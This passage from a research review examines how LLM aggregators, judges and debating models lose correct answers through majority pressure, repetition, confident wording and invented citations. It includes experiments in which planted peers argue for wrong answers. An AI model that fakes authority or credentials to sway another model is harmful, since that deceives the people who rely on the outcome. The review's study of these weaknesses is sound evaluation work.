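There was so little to recover because all five answers were the same letter in 520 of the 594 pools, and in those pools the selector's choice couldn't change the result. All 28 losses happened in the other 74 pools. The selector therefore lost the correct answer in at least 38% of the pools that offered both a choice and a correct answer. The overall rate is only 9% mostly because it includes hundreds of unanimous pools, where a correct answer couldn't be lost.

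Qwen3.5-9B gave less varied answers and left less to recover, although one might expect the opposite from a weaker model. Of its pools, 94.4% were unanimous and only 0.67% were recoverable. Hu concludes that the room for improvement depends on the task, the model and the sampling settings together, so a figure for GPQA means little without the model and settings.

The same-family selector gained 3.5 points on LiveCodeBench with a similar harm rate, but 11.7% of the observations there were recoverable. GPQA-Diamond had so few recoverable questions that even the selector's 59% recovery rate on LiveCodeBench would have yielded only about 11 correct answers, fewer than the 15 it spoiled.

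Hu also tested selectors on 250 hard MATH problems with three seeds, this time comparing their choices with the majority answer. The same-family selector corrected 17 wrong majority answers but replaced 41 correct ones with wrong ones, a net loss of 3.2 points. The smaller selector corrected 20 and spoiled 34. These figures give a minimum for the number of correct answers lost, but a loss rate would also require the number of available correct answers. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), GPT-4o judged debates between models and also overturned the majority wrongly more often than correctly, 94 times compared with 70 on 686 split questions.

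### Small models as judges

Yang and colleagues worked with open models of three to eight billion parameters. Usually, three agents answered a question and exchanged views over three rounds. One baseline, a plain judge, then read the full traces and picked an answer. A second baseline, a re-solver, worked the problem from scratch. The paper reports how often each baseline was right when a majority of the agents were right and when only a minority were. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and AMC contains competition problems.

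| Baseline | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, only a minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, only a minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 89.60% | 6.70% | 83.33% | 72.73% |
| Re-solver | 76.87% | 34.65% | 75.00% | 3.64% |
| Cases, inferred | 147 | 101 | 12 | 11 |

The case numbers in the last row are inferred from the percentages. For example, 35 of 101 is 34.65%, and 113 of 147 is 76.87%. However, the plain judge's two GSM8K figures match these totals only roughly, and 3.64% is impossible with 11 cases. Four of 11 would be 36.4%, so the decimal point may be misplaced.

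On GSM8K, the judge kept most correct majority answers but almost never picked a correct minority answer. The re-solver found about a third of the correct minority answers but got nearly a quarter of the correct majority cases wrong. On AMC, the judge's high rate of finding correct minority answers probably rests on 8 successes in 11 cases, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 94%.

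These figures can't be combined into a loss rate for GSM8K either. Majority voting gets 82% to 85% of all GSM8K problems right in these systems, so across the full benchmark, correct majorities should outnumber correct minorities by far more than 147 to 101. The cases must come from a subset with unusually many hard problems.

The two factual benchmarks in the first table are much better evidence because they have thousands of questions. MuSiQue requires combining several facts from supplied passages, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge. On each benchmark, there were about 287 questions where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, and the judge recovered the correct answer on slightly more than half of them. But it also replaced correct majority answers with wrong ones on about 131 questions in MuSiQue and about 192 in TriviaQA. The net result was a gain of 0.7 points on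 MuSiQue, which could easily be chance, and a loss of 1.3 points on TriviaQA.

### Mixture-of-Agents against the best single model

Tang and colleagues tested a version of Mixture-of-Agents with three proposers and one aggregator on nine benchmarks. The comparison below is between this system and the open model that did best on each benchmark's test questions, chosen after the results were known. The question counts are calculated from the percentages, except for Arena-Hard, where a model judges open-ended replies and the score is a preference rate.

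| Benchmark | Test questions | Best open model | Mixture-of-Agents | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | about 150 | 77.78 | 80.00 | +2.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 317 | 86.75 | 88.33 | +1.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 648 | 27.16 | 28.70 | +1.5 |
| AIME | 18 | 94.44 | 94.44 | 0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 900 | 87.44 | 86.44 | −1.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 37 | 78.38 | 75.68 | −2.7 |
| SWE-bench | 150 | 40.67 | 33.33 | −7.3 |
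| GPQA | 60 | 88.33 | 78.33 | −10.0 |
| SimpleQA | 1,298 | 54.01 | 42.99 | −11.0 |

These are net scores rather than loss rates, but they can show the minimum number of correct answers lost. If one proposer was right on 53 questions and the combination on 47, the combination lost at least six of that proposer's correct answers.

On GPQA, the combination scored below all three proposers, which the paper's appendix names as DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking (88.33%), DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (83.33%) and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 (80.00%). But there were 60 questions, of which the proposers answered 53, 50 and 48 correctly and the combination answered 47, only one fewer than the weakest proposer. The difference on LiveMathBench was also one question.

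According to the paper's main text, Mixture-of-Agents used as proposers the three models that had done best on each benchmark's training questions, but the appendix describes one fixed trio for all benchmarks. The difference matters on SimpleQA because the fixed trio leaves out Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507, the best model on that benchmark. The best model in the trio scored 49.31%.

If the main text is right and the best model was among the proposers, the combination lost at least 143 of that model's correct answers. If the appendix is right, the aggregator did not receive that model's answers, and the combination lost at least 82 (13%) of the best proposer's correct answers. Even the smaller loss is hard to attribute to chance on 1,298 questions, so SimpleQA is the clearest evidence in this comparison that combining answers can lose a substantial share of the correct ones.

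SWE-bench asks for a patch that repairs a fault in a software project. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the appendix's aggregator and one of its proposers, solved 61 of the 150 tasks alone. The appendix's combination solved 50, so it lost at least 11 correct patches that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had proposed. The gains on LiveCodeBench and Humanity's Last Exam were 5 and 10 questions, too few to conclude much about which kinds of task suit the method.

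### Pools from several developers

Most of the loss rates above come from one model answering several times. Mixing models from different developers should make more correct answers available. Two large studies measured this increase, but not how many of the correct answers an aggregator that reads the models' responses would lose.

Chen compared 15 models, among them Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 480 questions from four fairly easy benchmarks, the best model was right on 92.3%, and at least one of the 15 was right on 96.7%. On 200 questions from the harder MMLU-Pro, the figures were 85.0% and 97.0%. An aggregator that lost 5% of the best model's correct answers, about the harm rate of Hu's same-family selector, would lose 4.6 points on the easier set. It could gain at most 4.4 points there, by recovering every correct answer that the best model missed and another model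 gave. MMLU-Pro leaves more room for gains, but the best model's correct answers still outnumber the recoverable ones by seven to one.

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models from nine developers ten times on every question of 16 benchmarks. The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%. Choosing, for each question, the model most likely to answer it correctly would have raised that average to 88.8%.

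A model can answer correctly in one run by luck, so a single result may not reflect its chance of being right, and this matters for loss rates too. Picking the winners after seeing the results gives them credit for that luck. Fowler and colleagues found that this inflated accuracy estimates by up to 8.7%, even with ten runs per model.

Sometimes one model gives the correct answer, but even a careful reader of all the models' answers could not have identified it. Suppose that four models guess at random on questions with four options. At least one of them will be right 68% of the time. An aggregator with no further knowledge will be right 25% of the time, so its loss rate will be 63%, even though the models' reasoning gave it no grounds to choose better. Some of the losses on multiple-choice benchmarks are surely of this kind. Chen's results also suggest this, since the share of GPQA-Diamond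 questions that every model got wrong rose to 12.7% when the options were removed.

### What moves the loss rate

Much of the spread in the first table comes from how often the proposers disagreed. The loss rates are much more similar when we leave out the questions on which all proposers agreed, where no correct answer could be lost. On the remaining questions, Gemini 3 Flash lost about 37% of the available correct answers on Humanity's Last Exam, the small judges lost about 42% on MuSiQue and 34% on TriviaQA, and the loss rate on GPQA-Diamond was at least 38%. The overall rates for these four cases ranged from 9% to 27%. GPT-4o lost 29% on the split questions in *Minority Sentinel*. To predict how its own system will behave, a team should therefore measure the loss rate on contested questions and, separately, how often questions are contested.

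The effect of difficulty is harder to isolate, because hard questions also produce more disagreement. MuSiQue and TriviaQA can be compared fairly because the same procedure produced both results. Voting got 30% of MuSiQue right and 60% of TriviaQA, and the judge's loss rate was higher on MuSiQue even among contested questions. However, losses did not fall when web search made the proposers right far more often. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, search raised the number of available answers by 216, while the selector's losses went from 151 to 155.

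Stronger models lose a smaller share of correct answers on Humanity's Last Exam, but only partly because their answers agree more often. Kankariya and Arık split the questions into those with one or two different answers and those with three or four. In the second group, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 26% of the available correct answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost 45%. Across both groups, Gemini lost 11% and Claude lost 36%. If Claude's available correct answers had been divided between the groups in the same proportions as Gemini's, its overall loss rate would have been about 28%. By this rough calculation, more frequent disagreement explains about a third of the gap between the two models' overall rates.

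The rest of the gap may not come from the aggregator, because the same model also wrote the proposals. A weaker model may support its correct answers less well, which would make them harder to recognise. Hu's experiments separate the two roles better because both selectors read identical pools. Switching to the smaller model from another family raised the loss rate by 1.8 points on LiveCodeBench and 1.3 on GPQA-Diamond. On MATH, though, the smaller selector replaced fewer correct majority answers with wrong ones than the larger selector did. The aggregator's strength probably matters, but these comparisons don't show a large effect.

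Whether an answer can be tested seems to matter more. On the same LiveCodeBench pools, a selector that ran each task's visible tests lost 4.3% of the available correct answers, less than half the rate of the same-family model, and never replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one. This method can't be used on GPQA-Diamond, which has no such tests.

ARC-AGI-2 puzzles fall in between. Each comes with worked examples, and Kankariya and Arık prompt the aggregator to check the proposed solutions against them. The aggregator may also write its own solution, so the scores show only the minimum number of correct answers lost. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost at least 8 of 102 available correct answers and Gemini 3 Flash at least 7 of 53, somewhat lower rates than they had on Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3 Pro lost at least 16 of 56, or at least 25 if the lower of the two scores the paper gives for it is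 correct. Either figure is more than twice its rate on Humanity's Last Exam, so the instruction to check didn't prevent high losses for every model.

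## When wrong answers outnumber the right one

An aggregator is most likely to lose a correct answer when more proposers agree on a wrong one. Kankariya and Arık counted such questions for four models, and each picked the correct answer on fewer than half of them. But agreement between proposers is often good evidence, and an aggregator that ignored it would make other mistakes. How many of the lost answers an aggregator could have kept depends on how much evidence the extra votes provided.

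### What two votes against one are worth

Suppose a question has one correct answer and four wrong ones. Three proposers answer it independently, each with a 70% chance of being right. If their mistakes are spread evenly across the four wrong answers, each proposer has a 7.5% chance of giving any particular one. Now suppose two proposers answer A and one answers B.

If A is correct, two proposers were right and one made a particular mistake. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.075, or about 3.7%. If B is correct, one proposer was right and two made the same mistake, which has a chance of 0.7 × 0.075 × 0.075, or about 0.4%. Provided that nothing else favors either answer, the odds for A over B are

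**(0.7 × 0.7 × 0.075) / (0.7 × 0.075 × 0.075) = 0.7 / 0.075 ≈ 9.3 to 1**

One of the two votes for A cancels the vote for B. The other puts the odds at 9.3 to 1 in favor of A, because a proposer is 9.3 times as likely to give the correct answer as any particular wrong one. A third vote for A would multiply the odds by 9.3 again, making them 87 to 1. Agreement is strong evidence here because independent proposers rarely make the same mistake.

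Other assumptions can remove most or all of this advantage:

| How the proposers behave | Odds for the pair's answer |
|---|---|
| Independent, each 70% accurate, mistakes spread over four wrong answers | 9.3 to 1 |
| The same, but one of the pair copies the other on one question in five | 2.9 to 1 |
| Independent, each 70% accurate, but every mistake falls on one tempting wrong answer | 2.3 to 1 |
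| Independent, the lone proposer 90% accurate and the pair 60% | 1 to 1 |
| Each 70% accurate, but one of the pair always copies the other | 1 to 1 |

If the two models that agree are each right 60% of the time and the lone proposer is right 90% of the time, the two calculations happen to give the same result, 0.9%. The calculation is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.025 if the pair is right, and 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 if the lone proposer is. If one of the pair always copies the other, its vote adds no information, so each answer has only one independent vote.

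Even occasional copying makes shared mistakes much more common. If the second proposer copies the first on one question in five, the chance that it repeats a correct answer is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76%. The chance that it repeats a particular wrong answer is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.075, or 26%. The ratio between these chances is 2.9 to 1, compared with 9.3 to 1 without copying.

### How much weaker real majorities are

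In *Minority Sentinel*, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. Each model then revised its answer twice after reading the other two models' answers. The final answers split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of them (25.5%). The pair was therefore right on at most 511, no more than about 2.9 times as often as the lone model.

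The true odds are probably lower. The paper counts the majority as correct on all 511 questions, but both answers may have been wrong on some of them. If the pair was right on all 511, the majority answer was right on only 74% of the other 1,068 questions, where the three models presumably agreed. That would be odd, because it would make full agreement no more reliable than a two-to-one split.

The odds also vary a lot by benchmark. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, the lone model was right on 21 of 150 splits. On CommonsenseQA it was right on 54 of 115, so the odds for the pair were at most 1.1 to 1. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, as in the calculation above, and the majority answer was right on about 55% of questions. If three independent models were each 55% accurate, the odds for the pair would be 4.9 to 1.

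Correlated errors could explain the shortfall. Models trained on similar text may choose the same wrong option, and some questions make this more likely. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) reproduces a CommonsenseQA question about what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing. The options include both "wearing out" and "falling apart", so two models could easily agree on the one marked wrong in the answer key.

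Unequal accuracy is another possible explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 is more than a year newer than GPT-4o-mini, so it may often have been the only model with the right answer. The debate could also have lowered the odds, because the models voted only after reading each other's responses twice, and some of the pairs may have formed when one model adopted another's answer. Comparing the splits before and after the debate, along with each model's own accuracy, would help to separate these explanations, but the published totals aren't enough to do this.

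### How often models make the same mistakes

Runs of a single model are far from independent. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran GPT-4o five times on each of 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. Their counts imply that all five runs gave the same wrong answer on about 560 questions, roughly 15% of the questions on which all five agreed. Five independent runs with 75% accuracy and nine wrong options would all agree on a wrong answer less than once for every million times they all agreed on the right one. The runs used a temperature of 0, so they were nearly identical.

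Models from different developers also fail together much more often than expected by chance. Chen's 15 models were all wrong on about 16 of 480 fairly easy questions. Even if each model had been right only half the time, independent errors would probably not have produced a single such question. But these shared failures create a wrong majority only when enough models give the same wrong answer.

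*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, 2026) offers indirect evidence that related models are more alike. In 57,477 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, where people judge two models' replies side by side, models from the same family tied 34.9% of the time, against 28.8% for models from different families. Maryanskyy attributes the difference to shared training. But a tie only means that someone liked both replies equally, and two models of similar quality can tie while making different mistakes. So mixing families probably reduces shared errors, but these figures don't show by how much.

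### Repeating an answer without adding evidence

An aggregator that reads the proposers' reasoning could ignore how many of them gave each answer. In *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeating an answer still affects the aggregator's choice.

The researchers used 220 competition math problems: 100 from the easier part of OlymMATH and 60 each from the AIME and HMMT contests. Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GLM-Z1-9B and Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, which have between 8 and 14 billion parameters, proposed the solutions. The researchers aimed to get three complete solutions per problem from each model, and they combined the models into all four possible groups of three. On average, a group's pooled answers included a correct one in 83.6% of cases, but majority voting returned a correct answer in only 72.2%.

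The models in each group then acted as judges on the problems where they had not all reached the same answer. A judge first saw every distinct answer once, each with a single reasoning trace that the researchers had rewritten in a common style. It picked one answer or rejected them all. The researchers then asked it again, either with the same prompt or with one of three changes:

| Second prompt | Correct choices that changed | Incorrect choices that changed |
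|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again | 11.7% | 44.2% |
| Answers in reverse order | 14.0% | 48.3% |
| Rival answer shown twice, with an exact copy of its trace | 18.9% | 56.2% |
| Rival answer shown twice, with a different trace | 19.1% | 59.8% |

The exact copy gives the judge no new argument, but it made the judge abandon a correct choice 7.2 percentage points more often than repeating the prompt did. Replacing the copy with a different trace for the same rival answer added only another 0.2 points. Almost all of the effect on correct choices therefore came from the presence of a second supporting trace rather than from its reasoning. For incorrect choices, the copy added 12.0 points and a different trace added another 3.6.

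The copy also makes the prompt longer, which alone could change the judge's choice. Showing the judge's *own* choice twice would test this, since it would lengthen the prompt by about the same amount without favoring a competing answer. The percentages count every change of choice, including switches to a third answer, so they don't measure how often the judge switched to the repeated one.

The judge changed 11.7% of its correct choices when it received the same prompt again, so most of the changes to correct choices were not caused by repeating the rival answer. It changed incorrect choices much more often in every condition. Lee and colleagues use this difference in an aggregation method that treats a choice as more reliable if the judge keeps it when the rival answer is repeated.

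### Correct answers that proposers drop before aggregation

A correct answer can disappear before it reaches the final aggregator. In *multi-agent debate*, proposers read each other's answers and revise their own, often over several rounds, before a vote or an aggregator decides the final answer. The same loss can happen in the middle layers of Mixture-of-Agents. If the only proposer with the correct answer drops it, a loss rate based on the final round misses the loss, because the question looks like one that nobody could answer.

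Wynn and colleagues ran debates among three proposers, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in ten combinations. For each of three benchmarks, they drew 100 questions and repeated the test with five random seeds. They compared a vote on the initial answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. On CommonsenseQA, debate lowered accuracy for all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. The largest drop across the benchmarks was on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, where the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40.0% to 28.0%.

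Debate raised accuracy for six of the ten groups on GSM8K, and the group with one of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Overall, though, the proposers changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and they were most likely to drop a correct answer when no other proposer shared it.

Wynn and colleagues see this as a sign of social influence. But they didn't measure how often the proposers would have changed their answers if asked again without seeing any other answers. Some of the changes could have been random, as many of the judges' changes were in the repetition experiment.

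#### Separating random change from the influence of peers

Hao and colleagues included this control. They took 1,040 of the questions on which their five GPT-4o proposers had disagreed, which gave 5,200 proposer-question pairs. Each proposer answered again in three separate runs. In one it saw only its own earlier answer, in another it also saw the other four answers, and in the third it saw the others' reasoning as well.

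In 37% of cases, the proposer changed its answer when it was run again without any information from its peers. Hao and colleagues call a change conformity if the proposer kept its answer in that run but switched to a peer's answer once it saw the others' answers. In their third category, the proposer kept its answer in both of those runs and adopted a peer's only after reading the reasoning. This category is the closest of the three to persuasion.

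| What preceded the change | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request to reconsider, with no peers | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' reasoning, after resisting their answers | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Models changed the most answers, and dropped the most correct ones, by reconsidering on their own. Peers' answers led to slightly more corrections than new errors, while peers' reasoning led to slightly fewer.

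These categories describe what a proposer had seen but don't establish why it changed its answer. A proposer that kept its answer once without peers might still have changed it by chance the next time, so some random changes are probably in the lower two rows. Changes without peers aren't purely random either. In a separate test on GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

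The danger to a correct minority answer is clearest among the proposers that were right at first and stayed right when they reconsidered alone:

| Peers who shared the correct answer | Cases | Adopted a wrong answer after seeing peers' answers | After also seeing their reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of four | 98 | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| One | 238 | 41.6% | 61.3% |
| Two | 362 | 22.4% | 24.9% |
| Three | 768 | 6.3% | 6.5% |

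A proposer that was the only one with the correct answer nearly always gave it up after reading the others' reasoning. The prompt made this more likely because it showed the proposer its own earlier answer without the reasoning behind it, so the proposer read four arguments from its peers and none for its own position. An aggregator that receives every reasoning trace also sees the argument for the correct answer, so the rate at which proposers gave up correct answers shouldn't be applied to aggregators.

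Despite these losses, the group's majority vote was right on 77.35% of the 4,900 questions both after the debate and after the models reconsidered alone. The vote after reading peers' reasoning was right on 107 questions that the vote after reconsidering alone got wrong, and the reverse was true on another 107.

#### When the extra text is the problem

Longer prompts can also make proposers abandon correct answers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran groups of ten identical proposers through three rounds on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with unusually large numbers. Ministral-3-8B proposers that had a correct answer dropped it 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses. At least one proposer had the correct answer on 53.0% of the problems, but the group's vote was right on only 20.7%.

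Two other results suggest that something other than conformity is involved, although this looks like extreme conformity. The proposers agreed with each other less after debating than after revising their answers alone (42% compared with 55%). Accuracy also fell when the proposers read reasoning about unrelated problems, which contained no answer to conform to. The vote was right on 48.3% of problems after solitary revision, 31.3% after unrelated reasoning and 20.7% after debate. More than half of the drop between solitary revision and debate therefore appeared without any relevant peer answers. The other two models in the study behaved differently. Qwen2.5-7B dropped only 6.9% of its correct answers on the same benchmark, and its proposers agreed more after debating.

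#### Agreeing without being persuaded

A proposer's final answer doesn't show whether the others convinced it. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for evidence inside the models. They used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is?" The model first answered correctly by itself. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, without arguing for it. The model then answered again.

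Qwen3.5-4B switched to its peers' answer on 8% of questions, Gemma-4-E4B on 25%, Qwen3.6-27B on 39% and Llama-3.1-8B on 90%. These switches are unlikely to be random, because the models could answer the questions correctly on their own, and a switch counted only if the model gave the same answer as its peers.

Ni and Zou then used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal state into the words it is close to producing. They checked whether the correct middle step (here, Spain) was still present as the model began to give the wrong answer. In the Qwen3.5-4B runs where the model adopted the wrong answer, the correct middle step ranked among the top 100 words 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated place did. The gap was 22 to 24 points for Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma, and only 3 for Llama.

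So at least some of these models were still working out the premise of the correct answer while giving the wrong one. In the two Qwen models, strengthening the internal signal for that premise brought back the original answer in 41% and 19% of cases at the most effective setting. It didn't do this in Gemma or Llama. Ni and Zou caution that a premise inside a model isn't the same as a belief. A weak signal doesn't show that a model was persuaded, either, because the signal also nearly vanished in three of the models when a coordinator simply told them what to answer.

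In another version of the test, the model saw the three peers' answers before giving its own, which is close to an aggregator's position. The four models gave the peers' wrong answer on 43% to 77% of the questions they could answer correctly alone. This shows that a few identical statements with no supporting argument can override the answer a model would otherwise have given. These cases aren't losses in the strict sense, because no peer gave the correct answer.

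### When following the majority is reasonable

An aggregator that never followed the majority would do much worse than one that always did. On the 686 two-to-one splits in *Minority Sentinel*, the lone model was right 175 times and the pair was right at most 511 times.

Hao and colleagues show the benefit of deference in a controlled test. They took 250 cases in which GPT-4o gave a wrong answer and kept it when reconsidering alone, then showed it four invented peer answers. GPT-4o reached the correct answer 89.2% of the time when three peers were correct, 61.2% when two were, and 14.0% when only one was and the other three shared a wrong answer. Deferring to peers therefore usually corrects a proposer when most of them are right, but usually leaves it wrong when most of them are wrong.

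Discouraging all deference therefore gains little. In the fifth of cases where a switch was most likely, Hao and colleagues told proposers to change their answer only if they could find a concrete reason. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy.

An aggregator should overrule the majority when the reasoning gives it stronger evidence than the votes do. Suppose that one of two answers is correct, and that an aggregator judges which by reading the traces, making errors unrelated to the proposers' errors. If the votes make the majority answer 2.9 times as likely to be correct as the other, the aggregator should overrule it only if its judgments are more than about 74% accurate. The threshold rises to 90% at odds of 9.3 to 1 and falls to 53% at the 1.1 to 1 found on CommonsenseQA.

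In practice, an aggregator's errors are probably related to the proposers' errors, so it needs stronger grounds to overrule the pair than these thresholds suggest. On the 686 splits, GPT-4o overruled the pair wrongly more often than correctly, and it would have done better to follow the pair more often.

The case for deferring to the majority holds when the votes come from separate attempts, the proposers are about equally accurate, and the aggregator can't check the answers well. It is weaker when the proposers share training or have already adopted each other's answers. It doesn't cover the exact copies in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, because a second copy of a trace adds no evidence. It also doesn't apply when a program or a simple calculation can settle the question.

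Following the majority loses some correct answers even when it is the reasonable choice. If an aggregator knows only that two proposers chose A and one chose B, and the pair is usually right, choosing A is the best it can do. On those 686 splits, this policy would lose all 175 correct answers that came from a lone proposer. To save some of them without losing more elsewhere, the aggregator needs information beyond the vote count.

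The debate that leads to a vote can help show when a lone dissenting model is right. *Minority Sentinel* trained a small statistical classifier on 22 features of each debate, including whether the lone model had kept its position, how often other models endorsed each side, and how GPT-4o rated the reasoning. The classifier overruled the two-model majority on only 48 of the 686 splits and was right on 39 of them. This raised accuracy over all 1,754 questions by 1.7 percentage points, though the classifier recovered only 22% of the lone correct answers.

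That gain is probably a little overstated. For each benchmark, the researchers chose how readily the classifier should overrule the pair, using the same questions on which they reported the result. With a single setting for all six benchmarks, the best gain was 1.1 points.

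## How confidence, style and reputation sway the aggregator

An aggregator also reads what the proposers wrote, which can mislead it as the number of votes can. A wrong answer can come with fluent reasoning, a confident tone or a claim of expertise. In the puzzle about 9,351 digits, the proposal for 4599 ended with "Confidence: 95%".

In this section, a cue is a feature of a proposal that can change without affecting whether the answer is right or how well the reasoning supports it. For example, replacing "the answer is probably 15" with "the answer is definitely 15" changes the tone but not the reasoning. Researchers test whether a cue influences an aggregator by changing only that cue and checking whether the aggregator's choice changes.

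| Cue | How it can favor a wrong answer | How to separate it from the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | An overconfident proposer writes "95%", while a cautious one with the right answer writes "60%" | Swap or delete the numbers and keep the rest |
| Length and detail | A long derivation with one bad step looks more thorough than a short correct one | Pad the short proposal with text that adds no reasons |
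| Formatting and tone | Headings, equations and firm wording make a flawed solution look professional | Rewrite every proposal in the same plain prose |
| Position in the prompt | The aggregator favors whatever comes first or last | Reverse the order, and compare with a repeat of the original order |
| Apparent expertise | The prompt calls the author an expert, or the text cites research | Attach different descriptions to the same text |
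| Likeness to the aggregator's own writing | A familiar style seems more convincing | Have a different model reword the proposal, or change only the label that says who wrote it |

The order in which answers appear has had little effect in several recent tests. Reversing it barely affected the judges' correct choices in the repetition experiment by Lee and colleagues. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five models and found position effects of at most 0.04, compared with style effects of 0.10 to 0.76.

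### Confident wrong answers against hesitant right ones

The simplest experiments give a judge one right and one wrong answer and make the wrong one more attractive. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested each cue, such as confidence, on 500 pairs of answers. To test confidence, they had a model rewrite the wrong answer as established fact and the right answer as a mere possibility. The figures below show the percentage of pairs in which the judge still chose the right answer, where guessing would score 50%.

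| Advantage of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | 99.0 | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| Professional formatting | 97.6 | 95.2 | 91.2 |
| Greater length | 94.0 | 95.0 | 76.4 |
| Invented citations and credentials | 78.8 | 71.2 | 51.0 |

Confident wording alone rarely fooled these judges. Invented authority fooled them much more often, and Gemma did about as well as guessing. Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges did on the unedited answers, so the judges may have got some of the questions wrong anyway. But both tests used questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap of 20 to 42 points between them. Adding a warning about false authority to the prompt also raised Claude's score to 90.6% and Gemma's to 74.8%, which suggests that the judges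 often had the knowledge to choose correctly.

An invented citation is also false evidence, not only a stylistic feature. A judge that can't look it up has no direct way to expose it, and many aggregators can't look it up either.

Hedging a correct answer can make a small judge model much more likely to reject it, while adding confident wording may not help. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), the judges had a reference answer and only had to decide whether another answer matched it. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers, but only 47.8% after the researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure". It also rejected more wrong answers when they were hedged, so it had become stricter with all hedged answers rather than better at telling right from wrong. Adding confident phrases to correct answers also lowered its acceptance rate, to 90.1%. Hedging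 affected the larger Llama-3-70B much less, lowering its acceptance of correct answers from 94.8% to 91.8%.

The judge's prompt also affects how much a confident tone sways it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidates more assertive and tested three judging prompts. The change shifted outcomes toward that candidate by 0 to 2 percentage points under the most resistant prompt and by 8 to 14 points under the most susceptible one. A figure for "confidence bias" therefore applies to a particular combination of model and prompt.

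In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one copy of a small open model explain the right answer neutrally, another argue forcefully for a wrong one, and a third choose between them. Both answers had the same word limit, which varied from 30 to 300 words. Confident wrong choices were least common at 90 to 120 words for most of the five models, and for some they became more common again with longer answers. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers leave out needed facts and long ones give rhetoric more room, but they didn't test this explanation. They also had no neutrally worded wrong answers for comparison, so the effect of the forceful style itself remains unknown.

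### One representative and five peers

Most aggregators have a harder task than choosing between two answers. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to a real aggregator. A representative model read a question along with answers and short reasons from five peers, then gave the final answer. The researchers told some of the peers to argue for a particular wrong option, and varied the number of misleading peers, the model those peers used, the length of their arguments and their rhetorical style.

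The questions came from three benchmarks. MMLU-Pro tests academic knowledge with ten options per question. MetaTool tests whether a model can tell if a request needs an external tool, and which one. BBQ tests for social stereotypes. Some of its passages contain the answer, while others give too little information to answer, so the correct response is "unknown".

The representative's accuracy fell steeply once the misleading peers became a majority:

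| Representative and questions | 0 misleading peers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro science and mathematics | 53.8% | 51.0% | 47.8% | 41.2% | 29.3% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, same questions | 42.5% | 42.8% | 40.8% | 26.5% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o, BBQ race questions with the answer in the passage | 99.2% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 79.2% | 59.7% | 51.6% |
| o4-mini, same questions | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.8% | 88.4% | 82.6% | 71.7% |

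Each misleading peer replaced an honest one, which added a wrong answer and removed an attempt at the right one. These drops reflect both changes. When all five peers were misleading, none gave the correct answer, so those failures don't count as losing a correct answer.

Ko and colleagues told the representative not to explain its choice, so most of the models had little chance to check the arguments. The exception was o4-mini, because it is a reasoning model and works through a problem before answering. It resisted misleading peers better than GPT-4o when the passage contained the answer, but did worse on race questions where the correct answer was "unknown". With three misleading peers, it got 66.8% of those questions right, compared with 88.2% for GPT-4o.

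Replacing the misleading peers with a stronger model reduced accuracy further, mainly when there were several peers. With Qwen2.5-7B as the representative on MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 29.9% against three misleading peers running the same model and 22.6% against three running Qwen2.5-14B. With only one misleading peer, the same change lowered accuracy by about one point. Ko and colleagues call this "perceived expertise", but the prompt identified the peers only by number. The experiment can't show whether the stronger model sounded more expert or simply made a better case for the wrong option.

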